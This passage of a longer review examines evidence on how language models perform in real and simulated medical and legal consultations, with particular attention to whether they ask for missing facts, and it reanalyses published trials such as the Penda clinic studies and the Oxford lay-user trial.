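Avoiding one treatment error for every 14 visits is a real improvement for a clinic network with 400,000 visits a year. But about half of the visits with the assistant still had a treatment error, so the benefit is much smaller than the vignettes would suggest.

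The ratings also have weaknesses. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only a little more often than chance on whether it contained an error (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The doctors also saw only the notes. The assistant prompted officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the errors it appeared to prevent may have been questions that officers had asked but not written down, which would help explain why the largest reduction was in history-taking. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

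The assistant reduced treatment errors much more after Penda got officers to act on its advice. In the first month, the reduction was only 4%, which could have been chance. At the start, officers with the assistant left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the other group, who could not see the warnings. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach others, and showed the officers how they ranked. Unresolved warnings fell to 20% of visits, and the reduction in treatment errors rose to 13%. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so its exam scores could not have predicted this change.

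Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the assistant group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered. Their reports are also an imperfect measure of the quality of care, since patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

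### The trial with patient outcomes

A mostly different group of researchers then ran a registered trial at all 16 Penda clinics to test whether the assistant improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Family doctors who did not know which group a patient was in decided whether each event counted as treatment failure.

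Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the trial did not establish a benefit because the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw figures slightly favor the control group and the adjusted ones favor the assistant, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the assistant group but only 9% of the controls. If treatment failed more often there for reasons unrelated to the assistant, the raw comparison would make the assistant look worse than it was. The estimates favored the assistant in 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's figure is very uncertain.

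The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, so its result rules out a large benefit but a small one remains quite possible. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and few medical interventions halve such a rate. If treatment failure instead fell by 16%, as diagnostic errors had in the earlier study, it would drop from 2.0% to 1.68%. Detecting that change would take about 83,000 patients, according to a standard calculation that uses the trial's own allowance for patients seen by the same officer.

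Reviewers compared 2,000 visits and rated the officers' diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of notes higher in the assistant group. The University of Birmingham, which took part, announced the result as *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. That headline slightly overstates the result, because Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the specific decisions they could count, such as the correct use of antibiotics, malaria prescriptions or diagnoses of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

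Part of the explanation may again be that officers did not follow the advice. Reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 20% of them fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the reviewers thought 72% of these responses were unjustified. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives for using the assistant. Many control officers had probably also used an earlier version in 2024 and learned from it, which would make the two groups more alike.

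Following the advice more often would not always be better. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits with the 2024 version. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, but officers left their notes unchanged in 62%. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the advice was actively harmful in 7.8% of the visits. Officers adopted it at least partly in 59% of those cases, though no patient came to harm as a result.

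### Other live studies

Randomized trials of this kind are rare. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review that covered 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025 and found only nineteen prospective randomized trials with real-world data. Most other studies in live clinics are smaller, and in many of them the researchers selected patients carefully.

In one study, Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text, took histories from 100 people before urgent care appointments. Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and a physician supervised every conversation. These precautions are sensible for a first study, but the exclusion removed the patients for whom a missed warning sign would matter most. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* (2026) tested an older model with walk-in patients at an emergency department.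 The model recorded their histories well, and its diagnoses agreed moderately with the doctors', but it recommended more tests and hospital admissions. This caution would be expensive, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry their own risks.

Case selection can affect results in a live clinic just as it does on a benchmark. In a study of an autonomous primary care system, also described by Sivanathan and colleagues, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 visits where its confidence passed a preset threshold, and in 87.0% of the visits where it didn't. The study also excluded patients with several unrelated complaints or no reasonably clear diagnosis, so even the lower figure comes from fairly straightforward cases.

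## When the model has to ask for the facts

In most of the studies so far, an exam writer, a nurse or a clinical officer had gathered the facts before the model started. In the Boston study of abdominal pain, three older models lost more than 10 points of accuracy when they had to request test results themselves. Researchers have since built larger tests that withhold information, and some of these also score the questions a model asks.

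*AgentClinic* turns MedQA exam questions into simulated consultations, hiding most of each question so that the model has to ask for the rest. In the worst cases, a model's accuracy fell to less than a tenth of its original score. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, are old, but the medicine is the same in both versions, so a lack of medical knowledge cannot explain the fall.

### ClinDiag

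*Grounding Large Language Model in Clinical Diagnostics* does this with ClinDiag, a collection of 4,421 real cases from 32 specialties. Suppose the man with the kidney stone is one of them. At first, the model playing the doctor learns only that he is 30 and has a pain in his side. A second AI agent holds the rest of his file and reveals a finding only when the model asks for it, so the model won't find out whether he has a fever unless it asks for his temperature. The model takes a history first, and learns about the gravel if it asks about his urine. It then requests parts of the physical examination, orders tests such as an ultrasound, and commits to a diagnosis.

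The researchers assess each stage as well as the diagnosis, so they can tell a model that never obtained the decisive finding from one that had it and still got the diagnosis wrong.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and three sizes of Qwen2.5. According to *The Clinical Reality Check* (Pascal's Chatbot Q&As), a ChatGPT-written summary of the paper, models diagnosed about 57% to 61% of cases correctly when given all the facts and about 29% to 40% when they had to ask for them.

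A chatbot's summary is a poor source for numbers, but we can check these against the researchers' own *Supplementary File 1. Statistical Analysis Results*. It gives a chi-square value for each pair of models, which measures how clearly their accuracy differs. For two models that each answer n cases, with average accuracy p and a difference of d between them, the value is roughly:

χ² = nd² / (2p(1 − p))

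When the models were given all the facts, the largest chi-square value was 14.5, which for 4,421 cases means a difference of about 4 points. When they had to ask for the facts, the largest value was 118.1, or about 11 points. These differences match the widths of the ranges in the summary.

The researchers also trained a model, ClinDiag-GPT, on real cases rewritten as consultations. (The paper's abstract gives over 8,000 cases, and the project's code page, *ClinDiag*, lists 7,616 dialogues.) With all the facts supplied, ClinDiag-GPT was not significantly better than any of the other six models. When it had to ask for them, it beat all six, getting about 40% of cases right by the formula above, against about 34% for the next best, Qwen2.5 72B. If the training had only taught it which diseases were common in such records, it should also have done better on complete cases, so most of the gain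 probably came from asking better questions.

However, the gain varied by type of case. ClinDiag-GPT was well ahead on emergency cases, but its lead over GPT-4o on unusual and complex cases was not statistically significant. On rare diseases it had no significant lead over any model, and the chi-square values suggest that GPT-4o did better.

Better questions would not prevent most of the errors either. The ChatGPT summary lists wrong conclusions from sufficient information as a dominant type of failure, and the scores support this. Qwen2.5 72B was wrong on about 39% of cases when given every fact and on about 66% when it had to ask, so it would probably have gotten more than half of the failed cases wrong even with full information.

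### Dental exams and dental patients

*Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from late 2025 on exam questions and real cases. The exam had 4,258 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. For the cases, the researchers broke 118 real case reports down into facts for a simulated patient to reveal in conversation. They told each model to end the conversation only when it had enough information and was 100% confident of the diagnosis, and then to write a treatment plan.

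An expert panel agreed on 37 criteria and weighted them from 1 to 5 by how much harm an error could do. Sixteen of them concern safety and are scored all-or-nothing. For example, a model that recommends a dental implant without confirming that there is enough bone to hold it scores zero on that criterion, even if the rest of the plan is sensible.

The leading models scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on the exam questions and about 0.50 on the conversations. To find out how much of this drop came from missing information, Ma and colleagues also gave each model the full case at the start and asked for a plan immediately.

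| Model | Model has to ask | Full case supplied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT | 0.503 | 0.747 | 0.244 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.494 | 0.706 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.387 | 0.662 | 0.274 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.351 | 0.692 | 0.342 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.306 | 0.602 | 0.297 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.222 | 0.581 | 0.359 |

Every model did much better when given the full case. Ma and colleagues conclude that models score lower in conversation than on the exam mainly because they gather information poorly. But giving the two leading models all the facts recovers only about half of the drop. The rest probably arises in part because the model has to write a plan and is graded with a rubric instead of an answer key.

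Some of the difference in the table may come from the conversation format rather than from the model's questions. A written case is better organized than a long conversation, in which a model can lose track of something the patient said ten turns earlier. Giving the model the transcript of a complete interview would help separate this problem from poor questioning.

The differences between the models' scores also grew when they had to ask for the facts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same when given the full case, but GPT-5.2 scored 14 points higher when they had to ask. A clinic that compared them on complete cases would have seen little reason to prefer either.

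Looking up dental guidelines during the conversation helped much less than having the patient's facts. Looking up guidelines raised GPT-5.2's score by 0.036 and DeepSeek's by 0.139, but slightly lowered Baichuan-M2's.

Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, and MedGPT leads GPT-5.2 by less than one point. The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 with human experts. These correlations seem to come from ranking just six models, since 0.8286 and 0.9429 are among the few values that six ranks can produce. They therefore support the order of the models but provide little evidence on whether the grader scored individual conversations correctly.

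### Before all the facts are in

A doctor decides what to ask partly by using a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. If the list is too short, the doctor may never ask the question that would reveal the right condition.

Arya Rao and colleagues scored models at successive stages of a case, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). They tested 21 models (Labmate Online, *LLMs fall short in differential diagnosis if in initial low-data clinical consultations*, 2026) on 29 vignettes (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026). The models usually reached the right final diagnosis once they had all the data, but did poorly at the earlier stages, when they had to list the possible diagnoses. The study tests how a model handles incomplete facts, which is a different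 skill from obtaining more of them.

Rao's study and the emergency study in Boston judged models differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In Boston, o1 beat two doctors from the triage notes alone, but graders mainly checked whether the right diagnosis was among the model's first five. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the models in Rao's study had a broader weakness, in how wide their lists of possible diagnoses were and how well they maintained them.

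Rao and colleagues combine accuracy in five areas, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests, into one number called the PrIME-LLM score. It is the area of a polygon whose corners are the five scores, as a share of the largest possible area. On an ordinary five-axis chart with scores s₁ to s₅, that works out as:

(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + s₄s₅ + s₅s₁) / 5

A model that scores 0.9 at every stage gets 0.81 overall. If its score for differential diagnosis drops to 0.3, the overall score falls to 0.59, while a simple average would still be 0.78. A strong final diagnosis therefore compensates less for a weak start than it would in an average. The overall score also depends on the order of the axes. A model with two scores of 0.3 and three of 0.9 gets 0.45 if the two weak stages are on adjacent axes and 0.38 if they are not, so scores for the separate stages are more useful to a hospital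 than the total.

### Scoring the questions

None of these totals directly shows whether a model asked good questions. Ma and colleagues tried to measure this by dividing each model's score by the number of turns it took. This rewards efficient questioning, but it can also reward stopping too soon. A model that scores 0.30 after 5 turns gets 0.06 per turn, which ranks it above a model that scores 0.50 after 10 turns and gets 0.05, even though most patients would prefer the second model.

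Other researchers look at individual turns of the conversation. *Dr. Assistant* (2026) tests models on 147 questioning turns from real consultations, separately from its 242 diagnostic cases. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), the model lists three possible diagnoses, with its confidence in each, after every reply from the patient. A reader can see which reply moved the model toward the right answer, or whether it had settled on a diagnosis before asking anything useful.

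An evaluation can also penalize unnecessary requests, since a model could otherwise score well by ordering everything. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians while choosing medical tests with a lower estimated cost.

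### A client who says he was defrauded

Clients leave things out too, sometimes because the facts are embarrassing. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, scores models on whether they notice what is missing. It has 60 consultation tasks, 750 case analyses and 40 drafting tasks, drawn from court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases. Legal experts edited the real cases to add vague questions, emotional language and gaps in the facts.

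In the consultation tasks, each rubric point covers a decisive fact that the client has not mentioned and the model needs to ask about. A common problem is that the client uses a legal term loosely, for example by claiming fraud when the offense was illegal fundraising.

In an invented example, a client writes that an acquaintance took 200,000 yuan from him for a business, promised 12% a year and stopped paying in March. The client wants to know how to get him charged with fraud. A model could accurately explain the law on fraud, but the client hasn't mentioned whether the acquaintance also took money from other people.

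If he didn't, and the business was real, this is probably an unpaid debt. The client should keep his transfer records and messages and sue for the money. If the man advertised to the public and took money from dozens of strangers, it is probably illegal fundraising. The client should go to the police, because investors usually recover whatever money is left through the criminal proceedings, and a separate lawsuit may fail.

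Asking whether the client brought in friends and earned a commission on their money could change the advice again. If he did, he may have to repay it and could face charges himself, so he should see a defense lawyer before he talks to the police. A reply that explained fraud perfectly but included no questions would earn no points for either missing fact.

Shi and colleagues tested 24 models. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of the available points.

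| Model | Consultation | Case analysis | Drafting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.57 | 66.37 | 68.58 | 69.67 |
| GPT-5 | 78.71 | 62.92 | 68.54 | 67.76 |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.76 | 67.17 | 53.38 | 64.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.98 | 67.57 | 59.67 | 65.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.17 | 64.95 | 66.13 | 66.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.92 | 68.00 | 62.27 | 66.47 |
| GPT-4o | 47.86 | 41.66 | 17.86 | 35.76 |

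GPT-5.2's first place overall is doubtful. Its drafting score should be the average of its scores for plaintiffs' and defendants' documents, as it is for the other models in the table. Those two scores are 58.25 and 63.42, which average 60.84, but the table gives 68.58. If the two scores are right, its overall result falls to about 67.4, just behind GPT-5.

GPT-5.2's lead on consultation does not depend on that figure and is consistent with the dental results. In both studies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as GPT-5.2 when given the facts, but clearly worse when it had to ask for them. This is probably a real difference between the two models, since the studies cover different professions and used different graders.

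The scores come from an automatic grader, Gemini 3 Pro. On a sample of consultation answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with legal experts' scores, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 graded case analysis about as well as Gemini, so judging whether a question is relevant may be harder for some models than checking a legal argument.

Even the best model missed about a fifth of the consultation points. Shi and colleagues found that the models wrote fluently but often failed to connect events to their legal consequences or gave advice before confirming the key facts.

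In the drafting tasks, the client gives a disorganized account and asks for a legal document. Some models, particularly DeepSeek and Kimi, drafted claims for clients who had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the case, or filed them in the wrong court. A lawyer would raise these problems before drafting. Of the 24 models, 23 scored lower on plaintiffs' documents than on defendants', which Shi and colleagues attribute to this lack of judgment. A plaintiff's lawyer has to decide whether there is a case and whom to sue, while a defendant's lawyer responds to an existing claim. Shi and colleagues record which models made each type of error but not how often, so we can't tell how common the errors were.

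### Lack of ability or habit

A model may fail to ask because it can't identify which fact matters, or because it tends to answer without checking whether it has enough information. The second would be unsurprising, since exam-style questions always supply the facts needed, and training on thousands of them gives a model no practice in replying that something is missing. If the failure comes mostly from this tendency, better instructions might fix it with little effort.

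Some of the evidence suggests that models fail to ask for facts out of habit. *DxDirector*, which presents a system that starts from the patient's main complaint, had to set up its comparison models to request information instead of diagnosing at once. In PLawBench, the standard and reasoning versions of Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model scored 53.7 and 52.7 on case analysis, but 58.5 and 41.9 on consultation. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored almost the same on case analysis, but the reasoning version scored 12 points higher on consultation. Since legal analysis hardly changed within either pair, the differences in consultation more likely come from how the models respond to a client than from what they know about law. The results also suggest that longer reasoning does not reliably make a model ask more.

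Instructions alone have had limited success in getting models to ask enough questions. In the dental study, every model was told not to stop until it was certain, yet DeepSeek and Baichuan-M2 ended their conversations after notably few turns and got the lowest scores. They may not have followed the instruction, or they may have reached certainty where a dentist would still have had doubts. The second problem is harder to fix with a prompt, because a model won't ask about a gap it hasn't detected. The ClinDiag researchers tried adding more AI doctors and an AI critic to review the questions, but according to the ChatGPT summary, neither helped consistently.

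Training seems to work better. ClinDiag-GPT improved at consultations, though it had no advantage when given complete cases. *Dr. Assistant*, which was trained to question patients, performed about as well as GPT-5 on its developers' own tests. Newer general models may also have improved. In KlinikeBench, the best models of 2026 diagnosed most cases correctly when they could question a simulated patient, but they completed far fewer of the encounters properly.

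All these simulated patients answer from a complete file, but real users often omit symptoms or misjudge which ones matter. Programmers face a similar problem when a bug report doesn't explain what the software should have done. In either case, a model needs both to detect that a fact is missing and to hold back its answer.

A model may draft a claim for a client who lacks standing because it hasn't learned the rule on standing, or because it doesn't apply the rule when the client asks for a claim. A law firm could find out which by asking the model directly whether the client can sue, then running the same drafting task with and without an instruction to check standing first.

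## Members of the public using a chatbot: the Oxford trial

Most tests in which a model must ask for facts use another AI system as the patient, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers also tested the trial's three models on exam questions and simulated patients covering the same conditions. Few studies allow such a direct comparison between a model's exam score and what members of the public get from using it, although the models date from 2024.

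### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until all three agreed on where each patient should seek care. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Another is about renal colic, the condition in the kidney-stone exam question. The scenarios are written in the second person and include details of lifestyle and medical history that may not matter.

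Bean and colleagues asked participants which of five services they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Four other doctors had listed the conditions they would consider for each scenario. Participants got credit for naming any one of these.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model from Cohere that searches the web) or a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

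When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

The models alone chose the right service in 56.3% of cases, and chatbot users did so in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

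Bean and colleagues write on their research group's website that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment." The trial supports this for naming a condition but not for choosing a service. Choosing a service probably matters more, since it decides whether someone with bleeding around the brain gets to a hospital. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* says only that chatbot users did not make better decisions. Even so, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

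### Where the correct answers were lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so we can see roughly where the correct answers disappeared.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Relevant condition came up in the conversation | User named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
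| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because no relevant condition came up, and at least 34 more because one came up but the user left it out of the final answer. This is close to the even split that Raman and colleagues found for the same trial.

To find out why the models missed conditions they could identify from the full text, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. In 7 of those 16 conversations, the user added more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked.

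One participant given the gallstones scenario didn't tell the model, Command R+, where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. All three details could have pointed to gallstones, and a doctor would have asked about them. The participant had the answers on a screen that the model had no access to.

In the trial's best-known example, two GPT-4o users had the headache scenario, whose cause was a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in response to very similar messages, but only the second user said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. The example is therefore partly another case of a user leaving out information.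 GPT-4o's advice to the first user was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention however it started.

The models also made mistakes that had little to do with what the user left out. Two of them focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, "pre-eclampsia" in one case and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In one conversation, a model advised a participant in the UK to call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line. Some users also made the task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress.

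Users had trouble picking out the right condition even when the model suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Another study suggests that laypeople have trouble telling good medical answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all three favorably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were the ones laypeople found harder to understand. The ten laypeople, mostly young European women, are too few to show much about the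 public, but the result fits the Oxford trial's results.

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who use symptom apps and language models. They found that users rely on the technology to gather and analyze information, but combine it and make the final decision themselves. If a model lists two or three possibilities without indicating which is most likely or most dangerous, the user still has to do the hardest part, which is weighing them and deciding what to do.

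### How much of the drop is real

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% partly reflects how Bean and colleagues scored the answers. They gave full credit for one match and did not penalize wrong guesses, so a long list had a better chance than a short one. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average. Chatbots asked to name every relevant condition usually list more, so some of the 60-point gap probably comes from the length of the lists. The researchers could have limited this advantage by capping the number of conditions, as Brodeur and colleagues did in Boston.

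The choice of service is a fairer comparison, because the models and the participants each had to pick one of five options. Accuracy fell about 13 points, from 56.3% for the models alone to roughly 43% for the participants using them. GPT-4o alone scored 64.7%, clearly above its users, but Llama 3 alone scored 48.8%, which was not significantly better than its users. Even with every fact supplied, the models were much better at naming a condition than at deciding what to do about it.

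Spelling and wording explain little of the drop. Bean and colleagues scored the answers with software that accepted small differences in spelling. When they checked the software against 200 answers scored by hand, it had found 95.8% of the correct ones.

### The 236 exam questions

Bean and colleagues tested whether a standard benchmark would have predicted these results. They searched MedQA for questions that mention the conditions on the doctors' lists, found 236, and gave them to all three models. They then compared each model's accuracy on a scenario's questions with the accuracy of the people who had used that model for the same scenario. Ten scenarios, three models and two outcomes (condition and service) gave 60 comparisons.

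The model's exam accuracy was higher than its users' accuracy in 56 of the 60 comparisons, including all 30 for naming a condition and 26 of the 30 for choosing a service. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. This is good evidence of a level gap. A health service that expected patients to be right about as often as the model is on MedQA would greatly overestimate their accuracy.

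Bean and colleagues also claim that exam accuracy was "largely uncorrelated" with users' results from one scenario to the next. If exam accuracy did predict those results, a model that did better on exam questions about pneumonia than on those about gallstones, as GPT-4o might, should also have users who do better with the pneumonia scenario. The researchers found little sign of this, but they could easily have missed it with the data they had.

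The number of exam questions per scenario ranged from 6 on tinnitus to 40 each on pneumonia and anemia, with 11 on renal colic. For a model that gets 80% of such questions right, the standard error is about 16 percentage points on tinnitus, about 6 on pneumonia, and typically about 10 across the ten scenarios. Each group of users gave about 60 responses per scenario, so the standard error for their results is about 6 points.

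Random error of this kind makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ)

Here Rₓ and Rᵧ are the shares of the variation in each set of scores that reflect real differences between scenarios. Suppose the true accuracy of a model has a standard deviation of 10 points across scenarios, and that of its users 20 points. Then Rₓ is 10² / (10² + 10²), or 0.5, and Rᵧ is 20² / (20² + 6²), or about 0.92. Even a perfect correlation would then appear as about 0.68, and a true correlation of 0.5 as about 0.34.

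Ten scenarios are also very few for estimating a correlation. If the observed correlation for one model were zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.63 to 0.63. Combining the three models gives 30 points, but they aren't independent, because all three models had the same scenarios and exam questions. Even if they were independent, the interval would only narrow to about −0.36 to 0.36. The trial therefore can't distinguish between no relationship and a moderate one.

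There are still good reasons to expect a weak relationship. Most adults know what a common cold is but few have heard of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, so users' results depend a good deal on what they already knew. The matching is also loose, since an exam question can mention a condition without testing whether the model can recognize it from a patient's description. The researchers also added the tests of the models alone after registering their plan for the trial, so the comparison with exams is exploratory, unlike the comparison with the control group.

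The trial provides almost no evidence on whether exam scores rank models in the same order as their results with users. With only three models, the two orders would match perfectly by luck one time in six. All three models were also widely used in 2024 and did fairly well on MedQA, so a much weaker model might well have served its users worse. In the university's announcement, Adam Mahdi, a senior author, says that "we cannot rely on standardised tests alone" to decide whether these systems are safe. The trial supports this claim well, but the claim is narrower than saying that exam scores do not predict how well models serve users.

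### Simulated patients and real ones

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. They gave it the scenario, told it to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms, and had it talk to each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated participants did better than real people on both measures, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right service in 57.3%. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the right service or none did, so repeating a conversation ten times added little information.

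Real participants varied much more than simulated ones. One seems to have withheld symptoms on purpose to test whether the model's suggestions were right. Another explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". The instructions to the simulated participants included nothing that would produce either behavior.

The researchers fitted a line through the ten scenarios for each model and concluded from its slope that the simulations only weakly predicted real users' choice of service. For GPT-4o, the slope was 0.33 (±0.25), so when simulated accuracy was 10 points higher, real accuracy was about 3 points higher.

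But a low slope can go with a fairly strong correlation. The simulated scores mostly jump between 0% and 100%, while real users' scores vary less, so the line would be shallow even if both sets of scores put the scenarios in the same order. We can recover the correlation from the slope and its margin:

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

Here n is the number of scenarios and t is the slope divided by its standard error. If the margins are 95% intervals, as they are for the accuracy figures in the same passage, the standard error for GPT-4o is 0.25 / 2.31, or about 0.108. That makes t about 3.05 and r about 0.73.

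| Model | Slope for choice of service | Correlation | Slope for naming a condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.73 | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.63 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.43 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | 0.39 | −0.01 ± 0.51 | −0.02 |

The simulations may therefore have predicted reasonably well which scenarios would lead people to the wrong service, although the 95% interval for GPT-4o's 0.73 runs from about 0.19 to 0.93. They did not predict which conditions people would fail to name. Real users also lost the most on naming the condition, so tests that use simulated patients, including those of dental and hospital cases, probably overstate how well chatbots would do with the public.

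### Healthy people with a script

The participants acted out vignettes for £2.25 and were not ill themselves. Bean and colleagues chose this method to limit the risk to participants, but it could have made the task easier or harder than in real life.

It was easier because a doctor had already described the symptoms in plain words and a sensible order. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic outpatient study to show how much a good history contributes. For 66 of 80 new patients in that study, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the history agreed with the final one. A man with a pain in his side has no written description to consult when deciding what to mention.

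A real patient can press on his side to find out where it hurts, and he has a strong reason to keep asking until the answer makes sense. A trial participant can't check a detail that the scenario leaves out, and may just want to finish. However, *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analyzed 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that real users may also omit context unintentionally, which can lead to misleading answers.

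In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on apps that suggest diagnoses from symptoms and concluded that vignettes are not enough to evaluate them. They also reject samples of people who are already at a clinic, because those people have decided to seek care. They want researchers to recruit people in advance and have them record symptoms and visits as they happen, which would be much slower and more expensive than the Oxford trial.

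### Has the loss shrunk?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. No published trial seems to have repeated their experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 and reported what the users concluded, so we don't know whether the overall loss has shrunk. There is better evidence on whether a chatbot can get the facts it needs.

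*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to a Google chatbot in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the chatbot. The basic version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these worked from the standard questions that medical students learn, and the other two chose their own questions.

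Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the chatbot's final list of five included that diagnosis in 77.5% of cases when it asked standard questions and 72.1% when it chose its own. The difference could be due to chance. The versions that interviewed users were on average 27.6% more accurate than the basic version. This means the basic version's accuracy was about 47% if the figure is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is relative. Either way, asking questions made the same underlying model much more accurate.

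Doctors who read the same conversations did worse than the chatbot at listing the right diagnosis, though they could not ask questions of their own. The diagnoses came from the participants' own reports, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants supplied one. A separate sample of 1,509 Americans, recruited outside the Fitbit app, gave a similar result of 72.6%.

Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users. That explains at most the cases where no relevant condition came up, which account for less than half of the drop. They scored the chatbot's list but did not measure what people believed or did after reading it. A list of five diagnoses could make the remaining problem worse, since the Oxford users had trouble choosing from about two.

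An earlier Google project, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), did study users' reactions. Its chatbot asks for context before answering, and participants in a blinded comparison rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. They valued the questions even when the answer came several turns later. This is encouraging, because such a chatbot can't help people who give up before it answers. But the paper's four studies had 163 participants in total, and a layperson's favorable rating is weak evidence that the advice was right.

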